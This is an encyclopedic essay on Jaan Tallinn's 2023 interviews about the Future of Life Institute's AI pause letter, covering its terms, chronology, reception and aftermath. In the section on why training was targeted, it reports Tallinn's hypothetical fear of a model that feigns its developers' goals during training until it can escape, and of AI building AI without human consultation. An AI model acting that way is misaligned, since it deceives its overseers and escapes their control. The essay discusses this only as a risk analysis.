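# Jaan Tallinn's interviews on the 2023 AI pause letter and its aftermath

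## The letter, Tallinn's position and the record of interviews

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in March 2023. FLI, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from technology, mainly nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. The signatories wanted AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months, but no such pause took place.

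Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, co-founded FLI, the organisation behind the letter, and signed the letter himself. He had also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies whose training the signatories hoped to halt. He was a shareholder in the industry when he explained the letter to podcasters and reporters that spring.

### What the signatories asked for

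The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks "all AI labs" to pause. A lab here is a company that trains the most capable AI models, which in 2023 meant chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The letter says the pause should include "all key actors", so it was not a request for a unilateral pause, in which one lab stops while its rivals continue. The request was addressed to the whole industry but in practice applied to very few companies. FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, refers to "a very small pool of actors". Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn for The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, suggested to him that the call was really for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Tallinn agreed that these were the first tier "when it comes to doing the most dangerous experiments", with a second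 tier behind them.

The signatories wanted labs to stop frontier training runs, meaning the training of models more capable than any that existed. A lab makes a language model in stages, of which the first and by far the most expensive is pre-training, when the model learns to predict large amounts of text. The lab then corrects the model's behaviour, for instance with human ratings of its answers. Under the letter's terms, labs could keep selling the models they had, so a company could have gone on offering ChatGPT to the public or adapted GPT-4 to a particular trade.

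The letter contains no measure of power, so it is less clear how anyone would tell that a planned model was "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days after the letter became public, FLI proposed a measure in its FAQs, training compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. According to FLI, most researchers regarded training compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. FLI did not specify the threshold.

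The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months. They also wrote that labs should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks, and they set no date for this. They wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very demanding for a technology that, according to the letter, its makers could not understand or reliably control. Anyone who took the standard literally would have expected the pause to last beyond the autumn. FLI conceded in the FAQs that the wider measures would take more than six months. Tallinn's reasons for the six-month figure were tactical and had little to do with how long the work would take.

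The pause was also to be "public and verifiable", but the signatories did not explain how anyone would verify it. Fortune (2023) pointed out this gap on the day of publication, as did WIRED in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. Tallinn offered part of an answer two weeks later, when he told Labenz that pre-training takes place in only a few locations and uses so much energy that governments can see it. He compared pre-training to uranium enrichment. These features would help an inspector find a large training run, but the inspector would again need a threshold to judge whether the resulting model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

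The signatories wrote that if the labs could not put a pause in place quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". They named no government and set no deadline for the labs to act. The letter had no legal force and included no penalty for ignoring it. WIRED's reporter thought a moratorium unlikely within six months.

Alongside the pause the signatories listed seven things that developers and policymakers should work on:

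- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of compute
- watermarking, to help tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

None of these depends on a pause. They appear toward the end of the letter, and critics who complained that it only called for a pause missed them.

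The signatories wrote that they were not seeking "a pause on AI development in general", and they encouraged further work to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. FLI repeated in the FAQs that it did not want to ban other research or products already on the market. A footnote in the letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents. FLI added the 1975 Asilomar conference in the FAQs, where scientists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

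### Three dates in March

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 29 March, and most of the confusion about its chronology comes from that one-week gap.

Tallinn recalled an FLI call on 21 March, at which the idea of a letter seems to have taken shape. If his memory was right, the letter is dated the day after the call, which is very early for a text that he said went through several versions. The date probably marks when the letter was drafted or when FLI began to collect signatures. FLI wrote in the FAQs that it had circulated the letter under embargo, that someone shared it on social media too soon, and that pranksters then added false names to the list.

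The evidence that the letter was released on 29 March is solid. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, linked to the text from a discussion forum at 04:04 that day. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to the 29th. The New York Times, as quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, reported that FLI released the letter "on Wednesday", which was the 29th.

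WIRED quoted an earlier draft of the letter in which the pause covered "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5, and WIRED noted in a correction that the draft contained an error. The final text does not name any future model.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts six months from the date printed on the letter. Its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* puts the anniversary on 22 September 2023, but six months from publication would have ended on the 29th. The difference hardly matters for the outcome, but it does matter for the interviews, because the longest took place only two weeks after publication.

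### Tallinn's position

Newspapers usually call Tallinn a co-founder of Skype, and so does FLI. His biography for a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), calls him a "founding engineer", which is probably more exact. He came to AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The two met in March 2009 and talked for four hours in a restaurant at a San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn told Labenz that he had looked for flaws in Yudkowsky's arguments and found none.

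He then gave money and lent his name to people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, in 2012 and FLI in 2014. He also bought stakes in AI companies to have a voice inside them. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google acquired in 2014, and sat on its board. When Dario Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Tallinn led their first large funding round, of $124 million. Semafor reports that he took no board seat there and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted. By April 2023 he was a board observer at Anthropic, able to attend board meetings but not vote.

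These roles limit his testimony in different ways. He knew a great deal about Anthropic but could say little about it. When Labenz asked about a leaked document on the company's fundraising plans, Tallinn said that as an investor and board observer he could not comment on its accuracy, and he discussed only what would follow if it were accurate. Readers therefore cannot infer anything about the company from his reticence. He said he did not have much visibility into DeepMind, where he no longer had a seat.

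Tallinn was an insider, though perhaps he did not draft the letter himself. According to FLI, its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofit organisations. Tallinn says "we" when he describes the drafting, and he knows what the drafters argued about, including that the six-month period was added and removed in successive versions. He is therefore a good source on what FLI intended. He cannot speak for the other signatories, who by FLI's account learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign it. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, signed and then told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers, which were Tallinn's only concern.

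The published list of signatories identifies Tallinn by Skype, the Cambridge centre and FLI. It does not mention his stake in Anthropic.

### The interviews as evidence

*Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023) came out on 13 April. Labenz remarks in it that GPT-4 is "4 weeks and 1 day" old, so he and Tallinn recorded it on or about 12 April. The interview runs an hour and forty minutes and has a full transcript, which makes it the main source for Tallinn's reasoning in his own words. Labenz was a friendly interviewer, and says in his introduction that he hopes to show that "the pausers are not merely Luddites". But he pressed Tallinn on Anthropic and on what would have to happen before a pause could end.

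The transcript is good, but a person or program has tidied it. When Labenz turns to the open letter, the text reads "let's talk about METR", an organisation that tests AI models, but he almost certainly said "the letter". Yudkowsky's first name appears at one point as "Adeza". A second, rougher machine-made transcript of the same recording includes hesitations that the first omits. The two agree in meaning wherever they overlap on Tallinn's views, so the first transcript is reliable for what he argued but less reliable for his exact wording.

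That second transcript belongs to Future of Life Institute's *Special* (2023), a "special episode" that FLI's own podcast released on 6 July. The episode is a reissue of the April conversation, although its page doesn't mention this and Labenz appears as a "guest host" in Future of Life Institute's *Hollywood Talks AI*, a newsletter from that summer. In the FLI transcript, Labenz still welcomes Tallinn "to the Cognitive Revolution", and from the chapter on economic transformation onwards, every chapter starts exactly 77 seconds earlier than its April counterpart. Tallinn says in the conversation that the letter might still bring about an actual pause. He said this in the letter's second week, but the July date makes it look as if he still thought so in its fourth month.

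The London Futurists podcast released the half-hour episode *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn* on 26 April 2023. The two written records of its contents are a list of topics on the London Futurists page and an article by Calum Chace, who hosts the podcast with David Wood. Neither is in Tallinn's words. Chace's article, *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, paraphrases Tallinn's views and mixes in Chace's own, such as the remark that OpenAI's strategy of provoking a public debate was working. Chace is sometimes imprecise. He describes the letter as a call to pause the development of models "like GPT-4", although the signatories asked to pause only more powerful ones, and he gives 22 March as the publication date.

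The article is still valuable because it contains two things that Tallinn did not say as plainly to Labenz. He admits that he really wanted a pause longer than six months, and he gives a figure for a compute cap (a legal limit on the compute that a lab may use to train one model). Chace's page prints the figure as "1025 FLOPs" because it lost a superscript, but the topic list confirms that the number was 10<sup>25</sup>. The admission has no such independent check, but it fits what Tallinn had said two weeks earlier, when Labenz asked what would make him comfortable with ending a pause and he named no set of measures that would be enough.

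Semafor published its article on 28 April. Its reporter, Albergotti (2023), wrote that he had stayed up late one night that week to talk to Tallinn, so the interview took place only days earlier. The article contains Tallinn's bluntest statements about his investments, among them "Plan A failed". These short quotations are safe to use as Tallinn's words, but Albergotti selected them, and the text around them is his interpretation of Tallinn. Some of the story comes from unnamed people "familiar with the matter", particularly on why Amodei's group left OpenAI. Tallinn declined to tell Albergotti what he and Amodei had discussed. This article too misdescribes the letter, saying it asked for a pause "on new research", which FLI had expressly disclaimed.

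Tallinn also appeared on television that year. *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), an April newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), mentions a Deutsche Welle interview with him and two other signatories. FLI's newsletter and Semafor's *Does artificial intelligence pose a risk to humans?* (2023) both record his August appearance on Al Jazeera's *The Bottom Line*. In September, TRT World interviewed him for a segment on pausing AI development. The notices of these broadcasts show that he kept making the case in public, but they give only the subjects of the interviews and don't describe his arguments.

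Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (21 September 2023) includes a six-sentence written statement by Tallinn from the end of the six months. FLI gathered it, with seven others, for a press release in favour of regulation, and no interviewer asked follow-up questions. Tallinn writes that he supported the letter to make the fears of AI experts "known to the world". In April he had told Labenz that FLI wanted to create common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The September wording is vaguer, but the aim is recognisably the same, which is some reason to think he had not revised his account of the letter's purpose after he knew the outcome.

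Nearly all of the detailed evidence dates from 12 to 28 April 2023, within about five weeks of the date on the letter. Tallinn did not yet know whether any lab would pause. His April remarks are therefore good evidence of what he hoped for and expected at the time, but not of what the letter achieved.

Tallinn gave his later view on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, where he was a guest in May 2024 and May 2026. The longest chapter listed for the second episode, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, is "The Global AI Race Dynamics", at 33 minutes.

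## What Tallinn said the letter was for

Tallinn told Labenz that by the time of the FLI call on 21 March, well-known writers had started to voice alarm. Ezra Klein had compared the AI race to summoning minds in a New York Times column. Around the same time, the historian Yuval Noah Harari had worried in print about language models gaining access to language, which he regarded as civilisation's operating system. Tallinn had also heard such fears in private, some from people inside the labs. FLI had experience with open letters, so the people on the call thought of drafting another.

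Tallinn said that the letter would have been much better with several more weeks of work, but that FLI preferred to quickly put out something that felt "okay". This haste may be why the letter has no compute threshold.

### Common knowledge and a date

Tallinn said in The Cognitive Revolution that FLI hoped to create common knowledge that "a bunch of people are worried". Private worry has much less effect. An engineer who fears the next model may suspect that her colleagues fear it too, but she has a reason to keep quiet if she can't tell whether they would back her, and they have the same reason. A public list of names helps because every reader can see who is worried and knows that the other readers can see it too.

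According to Chace, Tallinn said that most heads of the labs were somewhat sympathetic to the arguments of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) but would not say so in public either. FLI wrote in its FAQs that it believed the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on. If so, making their views common knowledge could have made it easier for them to agree to pause. But the evidence for what the labs privately wanted is mostly what Tallinn and FLI said.

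The list of names was also less informative than Tallinn needed. In his blog post *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz mostly supported the letter but complained that its drafters had combined two different worries, about propaganda and lost jobs and about humanity losing control of its future. He was confident that they had done so on purpose, since a training pause would be a first step against either. Combining the worries brought in signatories like Peter Stone, who did not share Tallinn's concern. The signatures could therefore show that many people wanted the labs to slow down, but not that they feared for humanity's survival.

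FLI's other aim was to set a date for the labs to keep their own promises. Tallinn said that people at the labs talked sensibly about the need to coordinate and be careful, but never said when. One reason for the letter was to ask them, "how about now?" The letter quoted OpenAI's recent statement on artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level), which said that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit the growth of compute. The letter replied, "We agree. That point is now."

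"We agree" overstated how close the two positions were. OpenAI had said that a limit on the growth of compute might become important, while the signatories wanted the largest training runs to stop for six months. Still, the complaint about timing was fair, and Tallinn was not the first to make it. He referred Labenz to *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. It imagines an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask, but only once climate change "starts to be a real threat".

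Alexander also explained why a well-meaning lab might want to wait before slowing down. A lab that is ahead can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and safety researchers will learn more from studying dangerous models than harmless ones, so the lab should slow down later. If labs could be relied on to do that, it would have been better to pause then than in 2023. Alexander doubted that they could, because rivals had caught up with every lead so far, often within months. The researchers he spoke to also said that existing models gave them more than enough to study.

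### Why training was the target

Tallinn thought pre-training was the stage where developers have the least control. In the 1980s, he told Labenz, programmers built expert systems by interviewing experts and writing down their rules, so people could understand the result. Later, developers trained programs on examples that people had labelled. Now, in pre-training, they feed a model text with little regard for its content and leave the model to learn from it on its own. He considered this shift to less understandable methods the field's main misfortune.

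Tallinn called the current method of building AI "summon and tame". A lab spends hundreds of millions of dollars summoning a mind that it cannot control, then looks at what it has and tries to tame it. Chace identifies the taming as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human ratings to correct a model. Tallinn thought this worked on weak models but feared that a lab would soon train a model that nobody could tame. Rules about correcting or releasing models would then come too late, because the model would already exist.

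Tallinn also said a lab could not be sure that the taming had worked, because developers select a model for how it behaves, and many different motivations can produce the same behaviour. He was most scared of a model that realises it is in training and acts out the goal its developers want until it can escape. He described this as a possibility and did not cite a model that had done it.

When Labenz asked which threshold worried him most, Tallinn named AI development itself. He argued that a leader who delegates a task gives up some control over the outcome, and that AI companies were already rushing to delegate AI development to AI. Once language models can develop AI better than any human researcher, he said, the most capable systems will appear without human help and possibly without anyone consulting humans. He distinguished this from Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which one AI constrains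 another. He told the London Futurists that GPT-5, rather than people, might build GPT-6. In 2026 he told Manifold that developers were using AI coding agents to build the software for training the next generation, an existing example of the feedback he feared.

The letter does not mention AI that develops AI, and a pause would have addressed it only indirectly. Labs could have kept using GPT-4 in their research, but they would have had to do without a stronger model that might replace the researchers.

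Zvi also wanted to restrict training, but for a different reason. He thought the next model was unlikely to do harm during training, and worried more about what people would attach to it afterwards, such as plug-ins that let it act on other software. But a rogue group could add those attachments fairly easily, whereas training a large model takes money, time and specialised equipment. So someone could reject Tallinn's picture of summoned minds and still support restricting training.

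### The risk estimate

Labenz asked for the odds of a serious catastrophe in the next two, five or ten years. Tallinn instead gave a risk per generation of models. He put the chance of a "life ending disaster" at 1 to 50% for each tenfold increase in training compute, and said these increases were happening every 6 to 18 months. He took the geometric mean of 1% and 50%, about 7%, as a single estimate. He thought there was room for five or six more increases before compute ran out, which would take 2.5 to 9 years at that pace. At that point, he said, "we are more likely dead than not".

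That doesn't follow from 7%. If the steps are independent and each carries the same risk r, the chance of disaster in at least one of n steps is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. At 7% per step, that chance is 30% after five steps and 35% after six, and it first exceeds 50% after ten.

| Risk per tenfold increase | Chance of disaster within five steps | Within six steps | Steps needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
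| 1% | 5% | 6% | 69 |
| 7% | 30% | 35% | 10 |
| 11% | 44% | 50% | 6 |
| 13% | 50% | 57% | 5 |
| 50% | 97% | 98% | 1 |

For the total risk to pass one half, Tallinn needed a risk of about 11% per step over six steps, or 13% over five. Both figures are well inside his range of 1% to 50%, so his conclusion is compatible with his uncertainty even though his point estimate doesn't support it. At 25.5%, the ordinary average of 1% and 50%, the total would pass one half in three steps. It would also pass one half, reaching 54% after six steps, if the risk began at 7% and grew by two percentage points with each step. A rising risk would fit his view that taming stops working as models get stronger, but he didn't say that the risk rises.

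The range is Tallinn's judgement, and he gave no data or model for either end. When Labenz asked whether humanity had just survived a 7% risk with GPT-4, Tallinn said he really wanted to say no, but hindsight was now influencing him. Given what he had known beforehand, he thought it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1%. GPT-4's harmlessness is only weak evidence against the estimate, because a run with a 7% risk would still end safely 93% of the time.

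Tallinn was more guarded in 2026. He told Manifold that he tries not to be explicit about his odds of doom, for fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that in a world where he stopped working on AI risk "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". He gave no time period and was describing only that hypothetical, so the figure is not an update of his 2023 range.

### The argument for six months

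Tallinn told Labenz that the drafters expected people to ask what anyone could do in six months. They were persuaded, he said, by the answer that a six-month pause would create "confidence that we can pause". Zvi had valued the letter for much the same reason. He expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress, since labs could keep gathering data and improving their methods, then train a better GPT-5 half a year later. But he thought the biggest barrier to coordination is often a lack of faith that others will join in, and that a successful short pause would give people some of that faith.

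The drafters also considered what would happen if the labs refused. Tallinn concluded that it was better for a request for a six-month pause to fail than a request for an indefinite one, because people could have shrugged off the failure of an indefinite request by saying that the labs would of course have agreed to six months.

The reasoning is clever, but a refusal is harder to interpret than Tallinn allowed. A lab might refuse because its rivals would not stop, because it thought the danger remote, because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", or because it suspected that the six-month pause would be extended.

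That last suspicion would have been justified in Tallinn's case. He admitted to wanting a longer pause, "perhaps indefinite" in Chace's words, and did not expect six months to be enough to make language models provably safe. The letter does say "at least" six months, so he wasn't contradicting it. But a lab that agreed to pause to show that it was possible would also have made it harder to refuse the next request. Chace's summary also includes the argument that if the leading labs could not agree on six months, that would demonstrate an unhealthy and uncontrollable competition. It adds the tactical aim of forestalling the objection about China.

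In 2026 Tallinn told Manifold that the pause was meant to give society time to react to GPT-4. He said the deadline was intended partly to make it "very legible" that no pause is feasible without government intervention.

The three accounts agree that FLI debated the length of the pause internally and that the drafters expected to learn something from a refusal. In April 2023, Tallinn said a refusal would show that the labs could not manage even a short pause, or that competition had trapped them, but three years later he said it had shown that governments had to act. The later explanation follows naturally from the earlier ones, and the signatories had asked for a government moratorium if the labs failed to act quickly. However, when Tallinn explained the six-month figure to Labenz, he did not connect it with government, and he discussed regulation only after Labenz remarked that he had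 hardly mentioned it.

Tallinn's 2026 account also leaves out the possibility that the letter would succeed. In April 2023 he still put the odds of it somehow catalysing a pause at "double digit uncertainties both ways", and FLI's FAQs describe a pause by the racing companies as "the central hope". Hindsight has probably shifted his emphasis, though he did say "part of the reason", which allows for other reasons. Max Tegmark, another co-founder of FLI, gave a similar account much sooner, telling The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. Tegmark too was speaking after the outcome was known, so FLI's statement from March is better evidence of what the organisation hoped for at the time.

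### What a pause could achieve

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. Zvi reports that Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that it was a step in the right direction but that six months was woefully insufficient. Tallinn's own estimate gives some support to this objection. He estimated risk per tenfold increase in compute, not per year, so a pause by itself would only postpone the next dangerous step. It would lower the risk only if researchers used the time to make that step safer.

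One of Tallinn's suggestions was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He mentioned a list of 200 open problems in the field by Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked with DeepMind and Anthropic, and said people could do much of this work on the previous generation of models. He was also interested in evaluations, which test what a model is able to do. The Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, led by Paul Christiano, was developing them. Tallinn wondered whether labs could replace their "blind" training runs with runs that included tests at every iteration.

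The centre had already tested GPT-4, but Zvi thought the test was useful mainly as practice for later ones. By his account, the final model was substantially more capable than the version the centre had tested, and the testers had done less to help it act on its own than he expected the public to try within a week of release.

Tallinn also hoped that companies' incentives would change. If society came to regard large training runs as too reckless, companies would have a reason to find more responsible and legible ways of doing them, and to get more out of the models they already had. He favoured the approach of Conjecture, a London company he had invested in, which aimed to combine less capable models into a more predictable structure.

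His remaining hope was that people would gain experience. He said six months was a long time to spend "living with aliens on your planet". He didn't know what people would learn, but he hoped they would be smarter in the autumn than in the spring. He began to say they would be in a much better place by then, but corrected himself to "a better place".

Labenz countered that opponents of a pause saw no path to safety in any of this, and asked why anyone should stop without knowing where they were going. Tallinn did not offer a path. "Sorry, humanity. You have cancer," he replied. He said the prognosis was bad but not hopeless, and that if humanity survived, the future could be unfathomably better than the present. Earlier in the conversation, Labenz had described two new training methods that might make models easier to understand. Tallinn was certain they would not guarantee safety in the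 long run, but thought they might reduce the risk enough to take "one more step".

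## How the letter was received and what followed

### The signatures

Two weeks after publication, Tallinn was still astonished by the response. He told The Cognitive Revolution that FLI's earlier open letters had drawn about a thousand signatures or fewer, while the pause letter drew tens of thousands in the first few days, enough to cause technical problems.

The public counts from that week are much lower than Tallinn's figure. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported more than 1,100 names on the morning of publication. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors but gave no total. Its September newsletter put the total above 30,000. Tallinn's figure is plausible if he meant signatures submitted and FLI needed weeks to check them, but no count from the first days confirms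 it. He was wrong about the earlier letters, since FLI's 2015 letter against autonomous weapons eventually drew about 30,000 names too.

Tallinn attributed the technical trouble to volume, but FLI had also struggled to keep out false names after the embargo was broken. FLI said it had improved its process and that the names "on top of the list" were genuine, but it gave no such assurance about the rest. The 30,000 signatures are therefore better evidence of wide public interest than of expert opinion.

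Few signatories had a large training run to stop. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed, as did Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Tallinn had funded Conjecture, but it did not train the latest models. He told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign.

### What the labs said

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the fullest early answer, on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him at length. When the hosts asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". Tallinn relayed this accurately to Labenz. Pichai wanted regulation and time to think about it, but he did not endorse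 the government moratorium that the signatories had proposed as a fallback.

Tallinn also told Labenz that neither DeepMind nor Anthropic had said anything, but he was mistaken about Anthropic. A spokesperson had told Kahn on 29 March that it was helpful for people to begin debating different approaches to AI safety, and the company gave Semafor the same sentence a month later. The statement took no position on a pause, so Tallinn's mistake was small. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, added that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. That explains why Anthropic did not sign the letter, but not why it continued training, since a company can pause without signing anything.

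Tallinn thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that he appreciated the spirit of the letter, followed by a "but" whose details Tallinn could not recall. He believed he had read it in a news article and hoped he hadn't dreamed it. He may have been thinking of Pichai, who had said on Hard Fork that "the spirit of it is good, but" people needed to take their time.

Altman's best-documented reply came on 13 April, about a day after Tallinn and Labenz recorded their conversation, so it cannot be what Tallinn remembered. Speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Altman said there were "parts of the thrust that I really agree with", according to Business Insider. He pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release. But he complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", which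 was a reasonable criticism because the letter set no compute threshold.

At the same event, Altman said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, SiliconANGLE (2023) reports. On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If OpenAI kept to that, it went more than seven months after the letter without training GPT-5.

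This fell short of the pause the signatories wanted. Altman made no commitment that outsiders could verify, he spoke only of GPT-5 and not of every model stronger than GPT-4, and Google was meanwhile building Gemini. There is also no reason to credit the letter, because OpenAI told WIRED on the day the letter came out that it was not training GPT-5. The episode does expose a weakness in the request, since labs train flagship models at intervals and could pause for six months between two of them with little disruption.

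Altman did sign a different statement at the end of May. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) notes that the signatories included many leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter. The new statement described the danger more plainly than FLI's letter had, but did not call for a halt to any work. It came closer to the common knowledge that Tallinn had wanted, since people running the labs now said openly that they were worried, though it also showed that they could say so and keep training models.

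### Objections from opposite sides

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". Kahn quotes him arguing that AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food, and that only governments could enforce a pause, which would mean officials halting a technology they did not understand. Ng and Pichai agreed with the view of enforcement that Tallinn would express in 2026, but disagreed with him on whether the danger justified a pause.

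Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the danger more broadly. Chace reports that people had begun to describe the debate as Jaan against Yann, and that Tallinn knew of no valid argument for LeCun's position. Tallinn told Labenz that LeCun considered AI harmless because it would not pursue goals of its own and nobody would be stupid enough to give it bad ones. Tallinn cited ChaosGPT in response, a program that someone had built on a language model and told to destroy humanity. It was incompetent, but he thought it proved that if people can do something really bad with AI, someone will. ChaosGPT does refute the claim that nobody would try, but it doesn't show how soon such a program could succeed. According to Chace, most sceptics disagreed with Tallinn about the timing.

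Other critics thought the signatories were worried about the wrong things. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that the risks were about concentrated power, systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems, and had never been about "too powerful" AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said the letter fuelled hype and would probably benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. FLI replied in the FAQs that it cared about present harms too and had supported laws against them. That answers the charge of indifference but not Narayanan's point about hype, because warning that a product may overpower civilisation also advertises the product.

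Geoffrey Hinton shared much of Tallinn's fear and left Google that spring to talk about it, but he thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China if it did not happen in America. Tallinn told Labenz that China did not seem to be racing as intensely as the American labs, and that its government was less willing to let companies release systems they could not control. Chace adds that China could not plausibly have erased the American lead in six months. These are good arguments for a six-month pause, but Tallinn privately hoped for a much longer one. He accepted that over two years or more, the world would need international agreements on compute.

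No pause length could have satisfied both Yudkowsky and Hinton. A longer pause would have met Yudkowsky's objection that six months was far too short, but it would have strengthened Hinton's objection.

Some of the criticism was misplaced. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the draft, complained that people mistook the letter for a ban on AI research.

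### Six months later

In April, Tallinn still gave an actual pause double-digit odds and was more hopeful than some of his co-signatories later said they had been. Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that Elon Musk told a Paris conference in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had signed for the record. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the following month.

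In September, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, looked back on the letter in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said that people had been afraid to voice their anxiety in case others called them Luddites, and that his main goal was to make the conversation safe. By that standard he was "overwhelmed by the success". He pointed to Senate hearings, to politicians who now felt comfortable asking questions, and to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He did not think another letter was necessary, because FLI and others had already published detailed proposals and it was now up to politicians to act.

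Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, also looked to governments. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published the same month, he said he was "pretty hopeful" about the AI safety summit Britain was to host in November. He judged the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for American legislation in 2024, but Congress passed no such law that year. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

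It is hard to say how much of that year's activity the letter caused. FLI claimed in its newsletter to have kickstarted the conversation about existential risk. But Tallinn said FLI wrote the letter because prominent people were already alarmed. GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier and ChatGPT four months before that, and either could have worried voters and led to hearings without the letter.

The letter's clearest effect was on people who responded to it directly. Because of it, reporters asked Pichai and Altman about a pause, and both had to give reasons in public. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also says that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, used the letter to press its members for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. The evidence for other effects is weaker. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block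 new GPT releases in the same week the letter came out, which was probably too soon for the letter to have been the cause. In September, FLI noted that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had spoken of extinction risk in her annual address, but she was quoting the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from May. It is unknown whether that statement would have existed, or attracted so many names, without the March letter.

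### Tallinn's requests to governments

In April 2023 Tallinn hoped that within a few months the US government would require all AI labs to register, and would then forbid any model that needed more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. He told Semafor that a compute cap was the best thing governments could do.

Tallinn's proposed cap was stricter than the letter, which would have let labs train another model as powerful as GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twice Tallinn's limit, so the cap would have barred labs from repeating that training run.

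Tallinn compared enforcement to controlling uranium. It is much easier to detect enrichment than to stop enriched material from spreading, and a finished model can similarly leak or be stolen. So he wanted governments to intervene earlier, at pre-training. He welcomed the existing American controls on chip exports to China as helpful. Chace reports that Tallinn also accepted that military action might one day be necessary against an organisation or state that insisted on building the wrong kind of lab.

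Tallinn expected pre-training to get harder to police. He guessed that about a dozen organisations would be able to attempt a GPT-5-scale project within two years, though he said the guess came out of thin air. When Albergotti asked Tegmark about Tallinn's limit, Tegmark called it "one aspect" of what was needed. He proposed requiring chip makers to know who their large customers are and holding companies liable when their systems cause mass harm.

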